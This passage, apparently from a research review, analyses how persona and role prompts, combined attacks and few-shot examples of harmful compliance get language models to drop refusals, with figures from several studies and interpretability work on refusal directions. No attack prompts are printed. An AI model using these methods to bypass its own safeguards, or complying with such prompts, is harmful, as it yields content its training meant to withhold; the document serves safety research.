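The persona almost eliminated refusals, but the share of harmful answers hardly changed. At least 93% of the responses were neither refusals nor harmful. In one example, the model declined a request about identity theft in character by making jokes, noting that identity theft is illegal, and giving tips on protecting your own identity. The results for GPT-4o were similar, with refusals falling from 99.2% to 0.8% and harmful answers rising from 3.7% to 4.4%.

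When a model refuses a request, it usually apologizes and says it can't help, and it leaves out the harmful content. An instruction to be whimsical conflicts with the stock apology but gives the model no reason to include the harmful content. This fits the idea of competing objectives from the *Jailbroken* paper, but the instruction that prevails concerns only style, and the model can follow it without providing the harmful content.

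The experiment's design also favored personas of this kind. The genetic algorithm kept the descriptions that produced the fewest refusals, as measured by the classifier, and a persona that makes a model decline charmingly gets a perfect score. So the result shows that a role can remove the refusal while leaving the protection in place, but not that roles generally do.

Zhang and colleagues tested this by running the algorithm again and keeping the personas that produced the most harmful answers. The most effective was a charming manipulator with selfish motives. They compared the personas on a different set of 1,200 requests from the TrustLLM benchmark, which are already written as jailbreaks. GPT-4o-mini gave harmful answers to 22.5% of them without a persona, 28.8% with the playful persona and 45.1% with the manipulator. However, it refused more often with the manipulator than with the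 playful persona, 23.7% of the time compared with 3.4%. A role can therefore bring out harmful content as well as suppress refusals, and the best persona for one isn't the best for the other. The comparison used only one persona of each kind, so it is suggestive at most.

### Combining a role with another attack

Zhang and colleagues combined the playful persona with a persuasion attack, in which a language model rewrites the request so that it seems to have a respectable purpose (last two rows of the table). Persuasion alone succeeded 48.1% of the time and the combination 68.1%, even though the persona alone had achieved almost nothing. On GPT-4o, the success rate rose from 54.6% to 71.2%.

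The researchers' explanation is that the persona weakens the model's habit of refusing, so the second attack meets less resistance. In terms of the distinction above, the persona makes the model less likely to word its answer as a refusal, and the respectable purpose gives it a reason to include the harmful content. The results roughly support this. Adding the persona cut refusals by 59 points and raised harmful answers by 20, so about a third of the lost refusals became harmful answers. Most of the others presumably became deflections.

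An attacker who wants a detailed answer may gain much less than the jump from 48.1% to 68.1% implies. If a fifth of the responses had changed from a refusal, which scores 1 for harm, to a harmful answer scoring even 3, the average harm score should have risen by about 0.4. It rose by 0.03 on GPT-4o-mini and fell from 3.30 to 3.14 on GPT-4o. Either the additional harmful answers were mild, or the persona weakened answers that would have been more harmful without it.

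What the searches reward first also matters here. The manipulator was the more harmful persona alone, at 45.1% on the TrustLLM requests, but adding persuasion lowered this slightly to 43.7%, while the playful persona with persuasion reached 53.3%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the algorithm had specialised the manipulator for working alone. A simpler possibility, which nobody has tested, is that a scheming character doesn't fit with a request presented as respectable research.

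Combining attacks doesn't always help. Adding the playful persona to the GPTFuzzer prompt, rather than to persuasion, raised the success rate on GPT-4o-mini for both AdvBench and TrustLLM requests. On GPT-4o, the persona raised the rate slightly for AdvBench, from 10.4% to 14.8%, but lowered it for TrustLLM, from 43.1% to 40.7%.

The personas also worked, to varying degrees, on models that were not used to evolve them. The one evolved on GPT-4o-mini cut refusals of the AdvBench requests from 99.6% to 24.6% on Qwen2.5-14B but only to 87.5% on Llama-3.1-8B. However, adding the same persona to the persuasion attack on Llama raised the success rate from 49.3% to 80.5%, the largest gain in the experiment. Because a role that does little alone can still make another attack much stronger, testers have good reason to try roles in combination with other attacks.

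### Whether the choice of character matters

Assigning models the role of a rebel, a propagandist, a joker or a schemer has changed what they will answer. If developers knew which roles were dangerous, they could watch for them.

Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues (*Toxicity in ChatGPT*, 2023) used the system prompt in March 2023 to make GPT-3.5 Turbo speak like one of 90 personas, including dictators, journalists, athletes and plain descriptions such as "a good person". They asked it for negative remarks about countries, religions, professions and other groups. They recorded how often the model responded instead of declining, and used an automatic tool for rating hurtful language to score the toxicity of its remarks from 0 to 1. Each toxicity score is the highest from several tries, so it reflects the model's worst response.

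With no persona, the model responded 13% of the time, with a toxicity of 0.11. As "a bad person" it responded 96% of the time, with a toxicity of 0.62, and dictator personas averaged 86% and 0.40. It responded 38% of the time as "a normal person" and 52% as businesspeople, with toxicities of only 0.14 and 0.15. As with the playful personas two years later, an ordinary role made the model much more likely to respond but hardly changed how harmful the response was. Toxicity rose sharply only when the character was unpleasant.

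Deshpande and colleagues found that ChatGPT tended to be more toxic when playing personas that a model rated as bad. They asked an older OpenAI model how likely each persona was to be "good" or "bad", because ChatGPT often declined to say. The correlation between a persona's "bad" rating and its toxicity was 0.7. This makes sense if ChatGPT is imitating the character as its training text portrays them. The measured toxicity would then reflect the character's reputation, which may be unfair to a real person.

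According to *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026), Jie Zhang and others claimed in 2024 that models were easier to jailbreak if they scored higher on the personality traits of extraversion, intuition and feeling. If this held generally, a developer could make a model safer by adjusting its personality.

Park and colleagues tested whether particular personality traits have consistent effects when assigned in a system prompt. Their prompts used the "Big Five", the five dimensions psychologists commonly use to describe personality, and didn't mention safety. They used three existing attacks to turn 50 harmful requests into jailbreaks aimed at models with no persona, then sent the same jailbreaks to the same models with each of the five personas. They tested seven open-weight models released in 2023 and 2024, with GPT-4 as the judge.

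Without a jailbreak, none of the personas led any of the models to comply with a single request. With one, the personas made a large difference, in both directions. The table gives the success rates for an attack that tunes its wording using the probabilities the model assigns to its next token:

| Model | No persona | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
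| Llama-2-7B | 2% | 14% | 58% | 16% | 10% | 44% |
| Llama-2-13B | 14% | 38% | 14% | 18% | 6% | 22% |
| Llama-3-8B | 88% | 84% | 76% | 80% | 72% | 72% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 82% | 86% | 38% | 52% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 96% | 90% | 94% | 96% | 92% |

Assigning a conscientious persona raised the attack's success rate on Llama-2-7B from 2% to 58% but had no effect on Llama-2-13B, a larger model from the same family. An extraverted persona made the attack more successful on Llama-2-7B and much less successful on Llama-3.1-8B. The effect also depended on the attack. On Llama-2-7B, the same conscientious persona added only 4 percentage points to the success rate of an attack that has another language model rewrite the request, and it didn't change the success rate of a third attack, which evolves its prompts automatically.

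Some of the changes in the table could come from having a different system prompt at all, rather than from the personality the researchers emphasize. Every persona raised the rate on Llama-2-7B, where the attack had almost always failed, and lowered it on the two Llama 3 models, where the attack had almost always succeeded. A rate that starts at 2% or 90% has more room to move toward the middle than away from it. The attack had also tuned its wording to a model with no persona, so any change to the system prompt might make that wording less effective. Park and colleagues report that at least one of the five personas raised the rate in 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack. With five tries each time and only 50 requests, small increases would be common by chance, though an increase of 56 points would not.

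The content of the persona does have some effect, but its wording also matters a good deal. The researchers had GPT-4o write ten paraphrases of each persona and tested them on Llama-2-13B with the attack from the table. The five traits stayed in the same order, with openness the most vulnerable and agreeableness the least, and the trait accounted for about 74% of the variation in success between paraphrases. But for every trait, the attack succeeded more often on average with the paraphrases than with the original wording. For extraversion, the success rate nearly doubled, from 18% to 34.8%. The original agreeable persona looked like a defence because it lowered the success rate from 14% with no persona to 6%, but its paraphrases averaged 18.4%.

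These findings count against using a list of risky traits to judge role prompts, but they don't exactly refute the 2024 claim. According to Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, that work changed the models' personalities by fine-tuning, which alters the weights, and a trait acquired that way could behave differently from one assigned in a prompt. Deshpande's pattern holds up better because it is narrower. A model imitating a cruel person will say cruel things, because that is what imitating one means. It isn't obvious whether a conscientious or outgoing character will go along with a jailbreak, and in earlier work too, the same attack prompts could give very different results on different models. In the experiment by Shah and colleagues, the personas for harassment and bullying produced harmful responses 76% of the time on Claude 2, 2% on GPT-4 and never on Vicuna.

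Every day, businesses and hobbyists give chatbots a job or a personality, often with no intent to attack them. Park and colleagues tested 15 such roles from a popular public collection, using jailbreaks that succeeded 14% of the time without a role. A philosophy tutor role raised the success rate by 50 percentage points, and a software performance engineer role lowered it by 10. They found that neither the type of job nor the wording of the prompts readily explained the differences across the 15 roles, though a tutor who encourages open discussion of ethics might be easier to jailbreak. They recommend that developers test each model in a range of roles and report how much the success rate varies, because a single test with no role, which would have given 2% on Llama-2-7B, could miss most of the risk.

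## What changes inside a model when a role prompt removes a refusal?

A role prompt might remove a refusal by disguising the request so that the model no longer processes it as harmful. Or the model might still process the request as harmful, but with less effect on its reply. Researchers can't tell which is happening from replies alone, but with open-weight models they can examine the numbers a model computes between reading a prompt and writing its first word. Their findings mostly fit the second explanation.

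### Hidden states and the refusal direction

A language model represents each token of the prompt as a vector, a long list of numbers. It passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and each layer updates every token's vector using that vector and those of the tokens before it. A token's vector at a given layer is called a hidden state. The model computes the probabilities for the first token of the reply from the last prompt token's hidden state after the final layer, so the prompt can influence that first token only through this state.

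Researchers can also picture a hidden state as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions and measure how far it lies along any direction. Many think that models represent concepts as directions in this space. For example, the more positive a text's sentiment, the further its hidden states would lie along a "sentiment" direction.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction that controls refusal. They ran 13 open-weight chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. At each layer, they averaged the hidden states at the markers between the instruction and the reply, then subtracted one average from the other:

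r = (average state for harmful instructions) − (average state for harmless instructions)

This gave one candidate for every layer and marker. For each model, they kept the candidate that best switched refusal on and off for a small set of other instructions, and tested it in two experiments.

In the first experiment, they erased the direction. If r̂ is r scaled to length 1, the dot product r̂ · x measures how far a state x extends along it, and

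x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

is the same state with that part removed. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 new harmful instructions. With the direction erased throughout the model, they refused far fewer and gave unsafe answers. In the second experiment, the researchers added r to the hidden states at one layer while the models processed 100 harmless instructions, and the models began refusing those. Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous.

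These experiments change the model's computation directly, which an attacker with black-box access can't do. But a prompt also changes the model's hidden states, and the results suggest that it could remove a refusal by changing one narrow feature of those states. Arditi and colleagues found that optimised triggers do roughly this by suppressing the refusal direction.

### Recognising harm and refusing

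Later work has found more than one refusal direction. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, Wollschläger and others showed in 2025 that families of directions can control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal and finds a different direction for each. The directions for safety refusals are closer to one another than to the directions for refusals made because the model lacks an ability or the request is unclear.

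Yet steering a model along any of the 11 directions gives much the same trade-off between refusing more requests and refusing too many harmless ones. *There Is More to Refusal* attributes this to a shared core of features and describes other features that affect the style of each kind of refusal. A single direction can therefore control refusal well without being the whole mechanism.

For role prompts, it matters more that the models refused Arditi's harmful instructions and answered the harmless ones, so the difference between the two sets' averages could reflect harm, refusal or both. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They found that hidden states at the instruction cluster by whether the instruction is harmful, while hidden states at the markers after it cluster by whether the model refuses.

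When the researchers deleted the markers from the prompt, Llama 3 8B's refusal rate on harmful instructions fell from 96.0% to 58.9%. The rate fell less for Llama 2 7B, from 100% to 85.3%, and for Qwen2-7B, from 98.0% to 81.3%.

Harmfulness and refusal usually go together, and pushing a model's hidden states along the harmfulness direction can also cause refusals. But in a task that Zhao and colleagues designed to tell the two apart, pushing along the harmfulness and refusal directions had opposite effects on the model's replies. As *Minionese* summarises, this implies that a model's hidden states may still mark a request as harmful when a jailbreak has suppressed the refusal.

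### Tracing the signal through a role prompt

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, tested whether role prompts work this way. They took 520 requests from AdvBench and 400 from HarmBench, and wrote a harmless counterpart for each that kept its topic, grammar and form of output but dropped the harmful goal. They also wrote four role prompts, set in an academic analysis, a military briefing, a security exercise and a historical case study. Each surrounds the request with a persona, a scenario and closing instructions about the task and the answer, but leaves the request itself in plain words.

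The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B. Depending on the model and the set of requests, the models refused 41.0% to 99.4% of harmful requests when asked plainly, but only 0% to 10.4% on average with the role prompts. On the Llama and Qwen models, the plain requests came with a one-line system message that the role prompts lacked, which may account for part of the difference.

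To measure the internal signal, the researchers averaged the hidden states over the tokens of the request, separately for the harmful requests and their counterparts, and subtracted the second average from the first. The result is a contrast, a vector that captures how differently the model represents harmful and harmless versions of the same requests. They calculated one contrast for the plain requests (r) and one for the same requests inside a role prompt (δ), and compared them with a projection score:

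score = (δ · r) / (r · r)

The published formula also adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. A score of 1 means the contrast is as strong along its original direction as it was without the role prompt, and a score of 0 means none of it remains along that direction. For example, suppose the plain contrast is 4 units long and lies along one axis. If the role prompt leaves 1 unit along that axis and adds 2 units along another, the score is (1 × 4 + 2 × 0) / 4² = 0.25.

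Chowdhury and colleagues calculated the score in two places. Over the tokens of the request, they call it harmfulness retention. Over the markers that open the assistant's turn, which are the last thing the model processes before answering, they call it refusal transfer. They used only requests that a model refused when asked plainly, and compared those that it still refused in a role prompt with those that it didn't. These are the scores for the AdvBench requests, averaged over the last quarter of each model's layers:

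| Model | At the request, refusal lost | At the request, refusal kept | At the answer's start, refusal lost | At the answer's start, refusal kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.76 | – | 0.07 | – |

Qwen3-14B has no scores for kept refusals because it never refused inside a role prompt.

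The scores at the request are high whether or not the model still refused, so the models still processed harmful and harmless requests differently. Most of that difference had disappeared by the start of the answer. Chowdhury and colleagues call this "safety-relay attenuation", where the safety relay is the supposed link between registering harm and refusing. The difference shrank considerably even when the model went on to refuse, but the score at the start of the answer was still two to three times as high as when the refusal disappeared. The HarmBench requests showed the same pattern, with somewhat higher scores at the start of the answer.

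Some of the averages for kept refusals are based on very few requests. Llama, for example, kept only four of its AdvBench refusals under the academic role prompt. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison without the smallest groups and with a common reference contrast for both groups, and the gap at the start of the answer remained.

The high scores at the request are less surprising given that these models process text from left to right. Closing instructions that come after the request can't change its hidden states, so only the persona and the scenario, which come before it, could have changed them. The score is also an average over many requests, so it doesn't measure how reliably a monitor could use these states to flag a single harmful request.

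The low scores at the start of the answer could also have a simpler explanation. When the requests are plain, the model is about to refuse the harmful version and answer the harmless one, so its states should differ. In a successful role prompt it is about to answer both, and that alone might make the states more alike. The scores can't show whether a weakened safety signal causes compliance or only reflects it, so the researchers also tried changing the states.

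### Restoring the refusal

Without changing the prompt, Chowdhury and colleagues took the part of the contrast that the role prompt had removed, r − δ, and added it back to the hidden states at the start of the answer. On Llama-3.1-8B, their best settings restored refusal for every request in the group, with all four role prompts and both sets of requests. With the best settings, refusal rates were 76% to 100% on Gemma and 71% to 100% on Qwen2.5.

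The results for Qwen3-14B were much less consistent. The edit raised the refusal rate by 99 or 100 percentage points in three of the five reported cases, but by 26.5 points with the academic role prompt on HarmBench requests and 0.2 points with the military role prompt on AdvBench requests.

The opposite edit removed the contrast's direction while the models processed plain harmful requests that they would normally refuse. At the best settings, Llama and Qwen2.5 then failed to refuse 89% to 97% of these requests, and Gemma failed to refuse 56% to 76%. On Qwen3, the refusal rate fell by at most 6.4 percentage points on AdvBench and 33.7 on HarmBench.

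All these figures are best cases, because the researchers calculated the directions from the same requests they tested, tried many layers and strengths, and reported the strongest results. They describe this part of the work as exploratory.

The edits show that hidden states at the start of the answer influence refusal, as Arditi's experiments had already suggested. They don't show that the role prompt works by weakening this particular contrast, because adding a refusal-like vector can make a model refuse almost anything. In a related experiment, the researchers tried to undo the scenario's average effect on the hidden states. This reduced harmful answers in all four models, but it also raised refusals of the harmless counterparts by 33.5 points on Llama and 87.4 points on Gemma. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that whether their edits act through the contrast "remains unresolved".

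### Persona, scenario and closing instructions

The researchers also tested which part of a role prompt causes its effect. They divided each prompt into persona, scenario and closing instructions, and tested all eight combinations, from the request alone to the full prompt. They kept the wording and order of the remaining parts the same. The table gives the averages for Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5 over the four role prompts and 457 requests.

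| Parts included | Harmful compliance | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 78.0% |
| Persona | 17.7% | 73.3% |
| Scenario | 19.3% | 64.0% |
| Closing instructions | 26.4% | 64.6% |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% | 23.6% |
| Persona and closing instructions | 50.9% | 40.3% |
| Scenario and closing instructions | 65.8% | 23.7% |
| All three | 80.2% | 4.4% |

None of the parts has a large effect when added alone to a bare request. The full prompt produces harmful answers 80% of the time, compared with about 36% if the parts' separate effects added up. The persona adds about 4 percentage points alone, 31 when there is already a scenario, and 14 when there are already both a scenario and closing instructions. The last figure may be smaller partly because the rate was already high without the persona.

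Prompts with the persona and scenario drew refusals about as often as prompts with the scenario and closing instructions, but produced fewer harmful answers (50.5% compared with 65.8%). The playful personas that Zhang and colleagues tested also reduced refusals without an equal rise in harmful answers. Something else in the prompt has to draw out the harmful content, plausibly closing instructions that specify the answer.

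Some of these differences depend on how the answers were labelled. Language models did the labelling, and no one checked a representative sample by hand. Across all four models, the judges marked 9,302 of 58,496 answers as uncertain, including 8,001 that they had labelled as harmful compliance. Chowdhury and colleagues calculated that even if every uncertain label were wrong in the least favourable way, the scenario and the closing instructions would each still increase harmful answers when added to the other. In that case, though, adding the persona last could have either increased or decreased them.

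The choice of judge may also have affected the internal measurements. For the contrast scores, the researchers sorted Gemma's answers into refusals and non-refusals with a phrase-based screen, which found that Gemma refused 52.7% of the plain AdvBench requests. In the later test of the eight combinations, which used about half as many AdvBench requests, a language-model judge put the figure at 98.8%. The requests and settings weren't identical, but the size of the gap suggests that the screen missed many of Gemma's refusals. Gemma's "refusal lost" group may therefore include requests that it still refused, in words the screen missed.

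### Looking for the parts of the model responsible

Chowdhury and colleagues looked for the components behind these effects in only one model, Llama-3.1-8B, using AdvBench requests and the security-exercise role prompt. Each layer has several attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. The researchers ran the same request with and without one part of the role prompt, then replaced the outputs of selected components in the first run with those from the second.

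Three attention heads in a single layer accounted for much of the scenario's effect. When the researchers replaced these heads' outputs with those from a prompt that had no scenario, harmful answers fell by 56.2 points on 258 requests. For the closing instructions, replacing the output of one feed-forward network reduced harmful answers by 33.3 points, and replacing the outputs of three other heads reduced them by 29.5 points. Putting the scenario heads' outputs into a prompt without a scenario raised harmful answers by only 20.5 points, so these heads contribute to the effect but don't produce all of it on their own.

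The researchers had already used at least 230 of the 258 requests in earlier analyses that might have guided their choice of components. Repeating the measurements on these requests therefore shows that the effects are stable, but not how well they would carry over to other prompts.

It's also unclear what the scenario heads do. Chowdhury and colleagues suspected that the heads distinguish instructions to carry out an activity from instructions to analyse it. Swapping the heads' outputs between the two kinds of instruction changed harmful compliance by 44 to 59 points, but swapping them between different wordings of the analysis instruction also changed it, by as much as 25 points. The heads respond to something in the wording, but it may not be the distinction between carrying out an activity and analysing it.

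They also found no clear route from these components to later parts of the model. Replacing the feed-forward network and the heads involved in the closing instructions together had a larger effect than replacing them separately, but restoring the heads' original outputs left the network's effect unchanged. So they identified components that influence refusal, but the circuit connecting them is still unknown.

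The weaker signal at the start of the answer has been found in a wider range of settings than these components have been tested in. On the larger Llama-3.1-70B, the security-exercise role prompt raised the share of harmful answers from 2.5% to 34.2%. For requests that changed from refusal to harmful compliance, the score averaged over all layers was 0.74 at the request and 0.07 at the start of the answer. The researchers also had models write role prompts, inspired by GUARD, and found a similar pattern on 50 requests per model. But the heads they identified in the 8-billion-parameter Llama may not have counterparts in other models, and all four main role prompts came from the same team and have a professional setting. A rule-breaking character such as DAN might work differently.

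### The default persona and written reasoning

A chat model's default persona, the helpful assistant, may also be represented in its hidden states. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a direction associated with this persona. Deliberate prompting can push a model away from the assistant end of this direction, and the model can also drift away during some ordinary conversations.

This fits the idea that a role prompt changes how a model responds without hiding what the request is. It doesn't show that the mechanism is the same, because *The Assistant Axis* is about which character a model is playing, while the work on the safety relay measures how differently the model represents harmful and harmless requests. Researchers could test for a connection by moving a model along the assistant axis and checking whether this difference shrinks at the start of the answer.

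The persona results from Chowdhury and colleagues give only limited support to such a connection. They tried to reverse the persona's average effect on the model's internal states at the start of the answer, while the prompt also contained the scenario and closing instructions. Harmful answers fell by 16.1 points on Gemma and 3.7 on Llama, and barely changed on the Qwen models. However, their personas were analysts, officers and other professionals, who may not be far from the default assistant.

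According to Chowdhury and colleagues, Qin and others found in 2026 that models in role play can comply with a harmful request even when their written reasoning acknowledges the risk. This agrees with the finding that recognising harm doesn't guarantee a refusal. But it is weaker evidence about the mechanism, because what a model writes about a risk may not match the computation that determines its answer.

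Chowdhury and colleagues also tested Qwen3-14B with its reasoning mode turned on. Under the role prompts, it gave harmful answers to 91.1% of AdvBench requests and 87.9% of HarmBench requests, compared with 97.4% and 87.5% with reasoning off. The two settings had different limits on response length, so the small differences between them mean little. With reasoning on, the contrast was already weak before the model wrote any reasoning, and the reasoning rarely led the model back to a refusal.

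## How can a few examples of harmful compliance override refusal?

The in-context attack needs only a few examples of harmful compliance, which an attacker can reuse across requests and models. Each attempt takes a single query, whereas an automated search for a trigger can take hundreds of steps. The examples are also ordinary prose, so filters that look for gibberish are unlikely to catch them.

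### How many examples it took

Wei and colleagues tested the attack on four models with the AdvBench requests. They counted an attack as successful when phrase matching and the HarmBench classifier both classified it as successful, and a person decided when their results differed. The table gives the success rates, averaged over three runs.

| Examples in the prompt | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B | Qwen-7B | GPT-4 (June 2023 version) |
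|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 8% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 5 | 45% | 12% | 43% | 1% |
| 10 | 87% | 58% | 50% | 46% |
| 15 | 89% | – | 55% | 79% |
| 20 | – | – | – | 81% |

The gaps mark prompts that were too long for the model. The three small models could read only 4,096 tokens at a time, and Llama-2's long system message used up part of that. GPT-4 almost always refused when given five examples, but its longer context window had room for the 15 or 20 examples that overcame its refusals.

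The requests in the examples also came from AdvBench, which contains many near-duplicates, so some test requests were probably very similar to an example. The results therefore don't show how well a set of examples works on requests about subjects it doesn't cover.

Other researchers have had less success with the same kind of attack. In *Improved Few-Shot Jailbreaking Can Circumvent Aligned Language Models and Their Defenses*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) reported that plain examples almost never worked on Llama-2-7B, but that an optimised choice of examples, combined with other refinements, succeeded more than 80% of the time. In the 2026 tests by Nguyen and colleagues, the model judge counted only one success for this attack outside Vicuna, and Llama-2-7B and Qwen3-8B almost always resisted. The three teams used different examples and judges, and either difference could explain much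 of the gap between these results and the 58% in the table.

### A model as a mixture of two

Wei and colleagues explain the attack with a mathematical model that builds on *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023), which treats a language model as a blend of a well-behaved part and an ill-behaved part. Such a split is always mathematically possible. For instance, one could sort the sources of the training text into two groups and consider what a model of each group would write. A prompt changes how much each part contributes to the reply. Text that the ill-behaved part is more likely to produce counts as evidence for that part and increases its contribution.

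Wolf and colleagues proved that if the ill-behaved part has any weight and differs enough from the other part, some prompt will make the model behave almost as badly as the ill-behaved part alone. Safety training that makes harmful behaviour rare without eliminating it therefore leaves the model open to attack, though the prompt required may be too long for the model's context window.

Wei and colleagues apply the same idea to examples of compliance. They write the model's distribution over text as

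P = λ P_H + (1 − λ) P_S

where P_H is a harmful distribution, P_S is a safe one, and λ is the harmful weight, a number between 0 and 1. Safety training tries to make λ as small as possible. Each possible answer has a harmfulness between 0 and 1, and the model's risk on a request is the average harmfulness of its answers.

Their theorem gives a number of examples that is enough to make the model nearly as risky as P_H:

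k ≥ (1/Δ) × (ln 2 + ln(1/λ) + ln(1/ε))

Here k is the number of harmful examples and ln is the natural logarithm. The symbol ε is the gap that remains between the model's risk and the risk of P_H on the same request. The symbol Δ measures how strongly each example favours the harmful distribution. If a is the answer in an example and q is the request it answers, Wei and colleagues assume that

ln( P_H(a | q) / P_S(a | q) ) > Δ

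for every example. When Δ is 2, the harmful distribution is at least e², or about 7.4, times as likely as the safe one to give that answer.

### Why the number is small

The proof uses Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change the odds between two hypotheses. Here the hypotheses are that the text comes from P_H and that it comes from P_S. The odds start at λ to 1 − λ. Each example multiplies them by at least e^Δ, so k examples multiply them by at least e^(kΔ).

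Three assumptions make the multiplication this simple. First, both distributions give the requests the same probability, so only the answers count as evidence. Second, within each distribution, the answer to a request doesn't depend on earlier exchanges, so the examples change only the weights. Third, every example favours the harmful distribution by at least Δ. Wei and colleagues show that the remaining gap in risk is then at most (2/λ) × e^(−kΔ). Requiring this bound to be no larger than ε gives the theorem.

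Suppose that λ is 0.001, Δ is 2 and ε is 0.1. These values are invented. The formula gives

k ≥ (0.69 + 6.91 + 2.30) / 2 = 4.95

so five examples are enough. If each example multiplies the odds by exactly e², the harmful weight grows like this:

| Harmful examples | Weight of the harmful distribution |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.7% |
| 2 | 5.2% |
| 3 | 28.8% |
| 4 | 74.9% |
| 5 | 95.7% |

The first two examples barely change the model's behaviour, but the third and fourth change most of it, so someone who tested this model with only one or two examples would conclude that the attack doesn't work.

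Because λ appears inside a logarithm, making the model safer only slightly increases the number of examples an attacker needs. Cutting λ to a tenth raises the bound by ln(10)/2, or about 1.15, so the attacker needs one or two more. Seven examples are enough at a harmful weight of one in 10,000, and nine are enough at one in a million.

The theorem also covers the opposite case, in which a developer adds examples of refusal to the prompt. The formula is the same except that ln(1/(1 − λ)) replaces ln(1/λ). With the values above, that term is close to zero and two refusing examples are enough. Wei and colleagues connect this to their experiments, where they used only one or two refusing examples for defence but up to 20 harmful ones for attack.

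I don't think this shows that defending is easier than attacking, because the model in the example already gives the safe distribution 99.9% of the weight and so meets the target with no examples. If refusing and harmful examples are equally strong, each refusing example cancels one harmful example, so an attack with five harmful examples against two refusing ones leaves the harmful distribution with 28.8% of the weight.

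Safety training could also change Δ. Wolf and colleagues found preliminary signs that training a model on human feedback makes its undesired behaviour easier to distinguish from its other behaviour, which would make each example stronger evidence. In the worked example, raising Δ from 2 to 2.5 would cancel the benefit of cutting λ to a tenth of its value, so five examples would still be enough.

### Whether each example counts equally

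The theorem depends heavily on the assumption that every example adds at least a fixed amount of evidence. The GPT-4 results don't fit this well. We can treat the success rate as if it were the harmful weight and convert it to log odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. The log odds rose by about 0.9 per example between 5 and 10 examples, by 0.3 between 10 and 15, and by less than 0.03 between 15 and 20. If the early pace had continued, the success rate would have reached about 99% at 15 examples instead of 79%.

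This check is rough because a success rate over 500 requests isn't the same as a weight for one request. Some requests may be much harder than others, in which case the model would comply with the easy ones first and keep refusing the rest. Even the harmful distribution might give some answers that a judge would reject, which would cap the success rate.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, measured the effect more directly. They showed small open-weight models up to 128 yes-or-no questions, with answers that fitted a persona such as a narcissist or a psychopath. They then measured how likely the model was to give the persona's answer to the next question. Their formula for the log odds is

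log odds = b + γ N^(1 − α)

where N is the number of examples, b is the starting point, γ is the strength of the evidence, and α sets how quickly later examples lose value. When α is 0, every example counts equally, as it can in the theorem. Bigelow and colleagues estimated these numbers from part of their data on Llama-3.1-8B and predicted the rest, and the correlation between predictions and results was 0.98.

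They also pushed the model's hidden states towards the persona, the kind of intervention that restored refusals in the work on role prompts. This shifted the starting point b, so the model switched to the persona's answers after fewer examples.

Under the theorem, making a model safer can give more protection if each new example adds less evidence than the last. Suppose the starting weight is again 0.001, γ is 2 and α is 0.5, another invented value. The harmful weight passes one half after 12 examples, compared with four when every example counts equally. If safety training cuts the starting weight to a tenth, the attacker needs 22 examples, compared with five. The safer model therefore requires ten more examples instead of one more.

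*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) gives some support to the simpler version. In its formula, every example adds the same amount of evidence. Arora and colleagues fitted the formula to seven instruction-tuned models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, on tasks that included harmful requests from HarmBench. Its average error was 0.163, compared with 0.168 for a power law and 0.160 for a logistic curve. These differences are too small to show which formula is right, and the paper doesn't claim to prove that language models follow Bayes' rule.

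Bigelow and colleagues also did not compare their formula with one in which each example adds the same amount of evidence, and answering yes to a narcissist's question is quite different from writing harmful instructions. The shape of the curve, slow at first and then steep, is well supported, but how fast the evidence weakens is less certain.

### What the theorem can predict

Five examples were enough in the worked case, but Anil and others reported in 2024 that five harmful examples failed on Claude 2.0 and 256 succeeded. This is consistent with the theorem, which gives a number of examples that suffices for particular values of λ and Δ, but it means the values invented for the worked case can't be right for Claude 2.0.

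If Δ stays at 2, the formula requires 256 examples only if λ is about 10^(−221), which is implausibly small. If λ is 0.001, Δ would have to be about 0.04, so that each example raised the odds by only 4%. Numbers of this size could also arise if each new example added less evidence than the last. In the formula from Bigelow and colleagues, raising α from 0.5 to 0.7 moves the halfway point from 12 examples to 63.

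Wei and colleagues did not estimate λ or Δ for any of the models they attacked. Without those values, the theorem can explain why examples should work, but it can't predict how many a particular model will resist. It is still useful because it implies that a model that resists five examples may comply when given more.

The clean split between two distributions is also a simplification. Using a single λ assumes the model is equally safe on every subject, although a developer may have done more safety training on weapons than on fraud. Qwen-7B reached 43% with five examples and only 55% with 15, which looks more like a model that complies with some requests and keeps refusing others.

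The assumption that both distributions give requests the same probability may also be wrong. A long run of harmful requests might be more typical of transcripts in which the assistant refuses, since safety training uses many such transcripts. The requests would then be evidence for the safe distribution and partly offset the evidence from the harmful answers. As far as I know, nobody has tested this for the in-context attack.

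The theorem also treats the examples as affecting only which distribution the model favours. The harmful distribution answers the last request exactly as it would without them. In practice, examples with long, detailed answers might well lead to a longer and more detailed reply.

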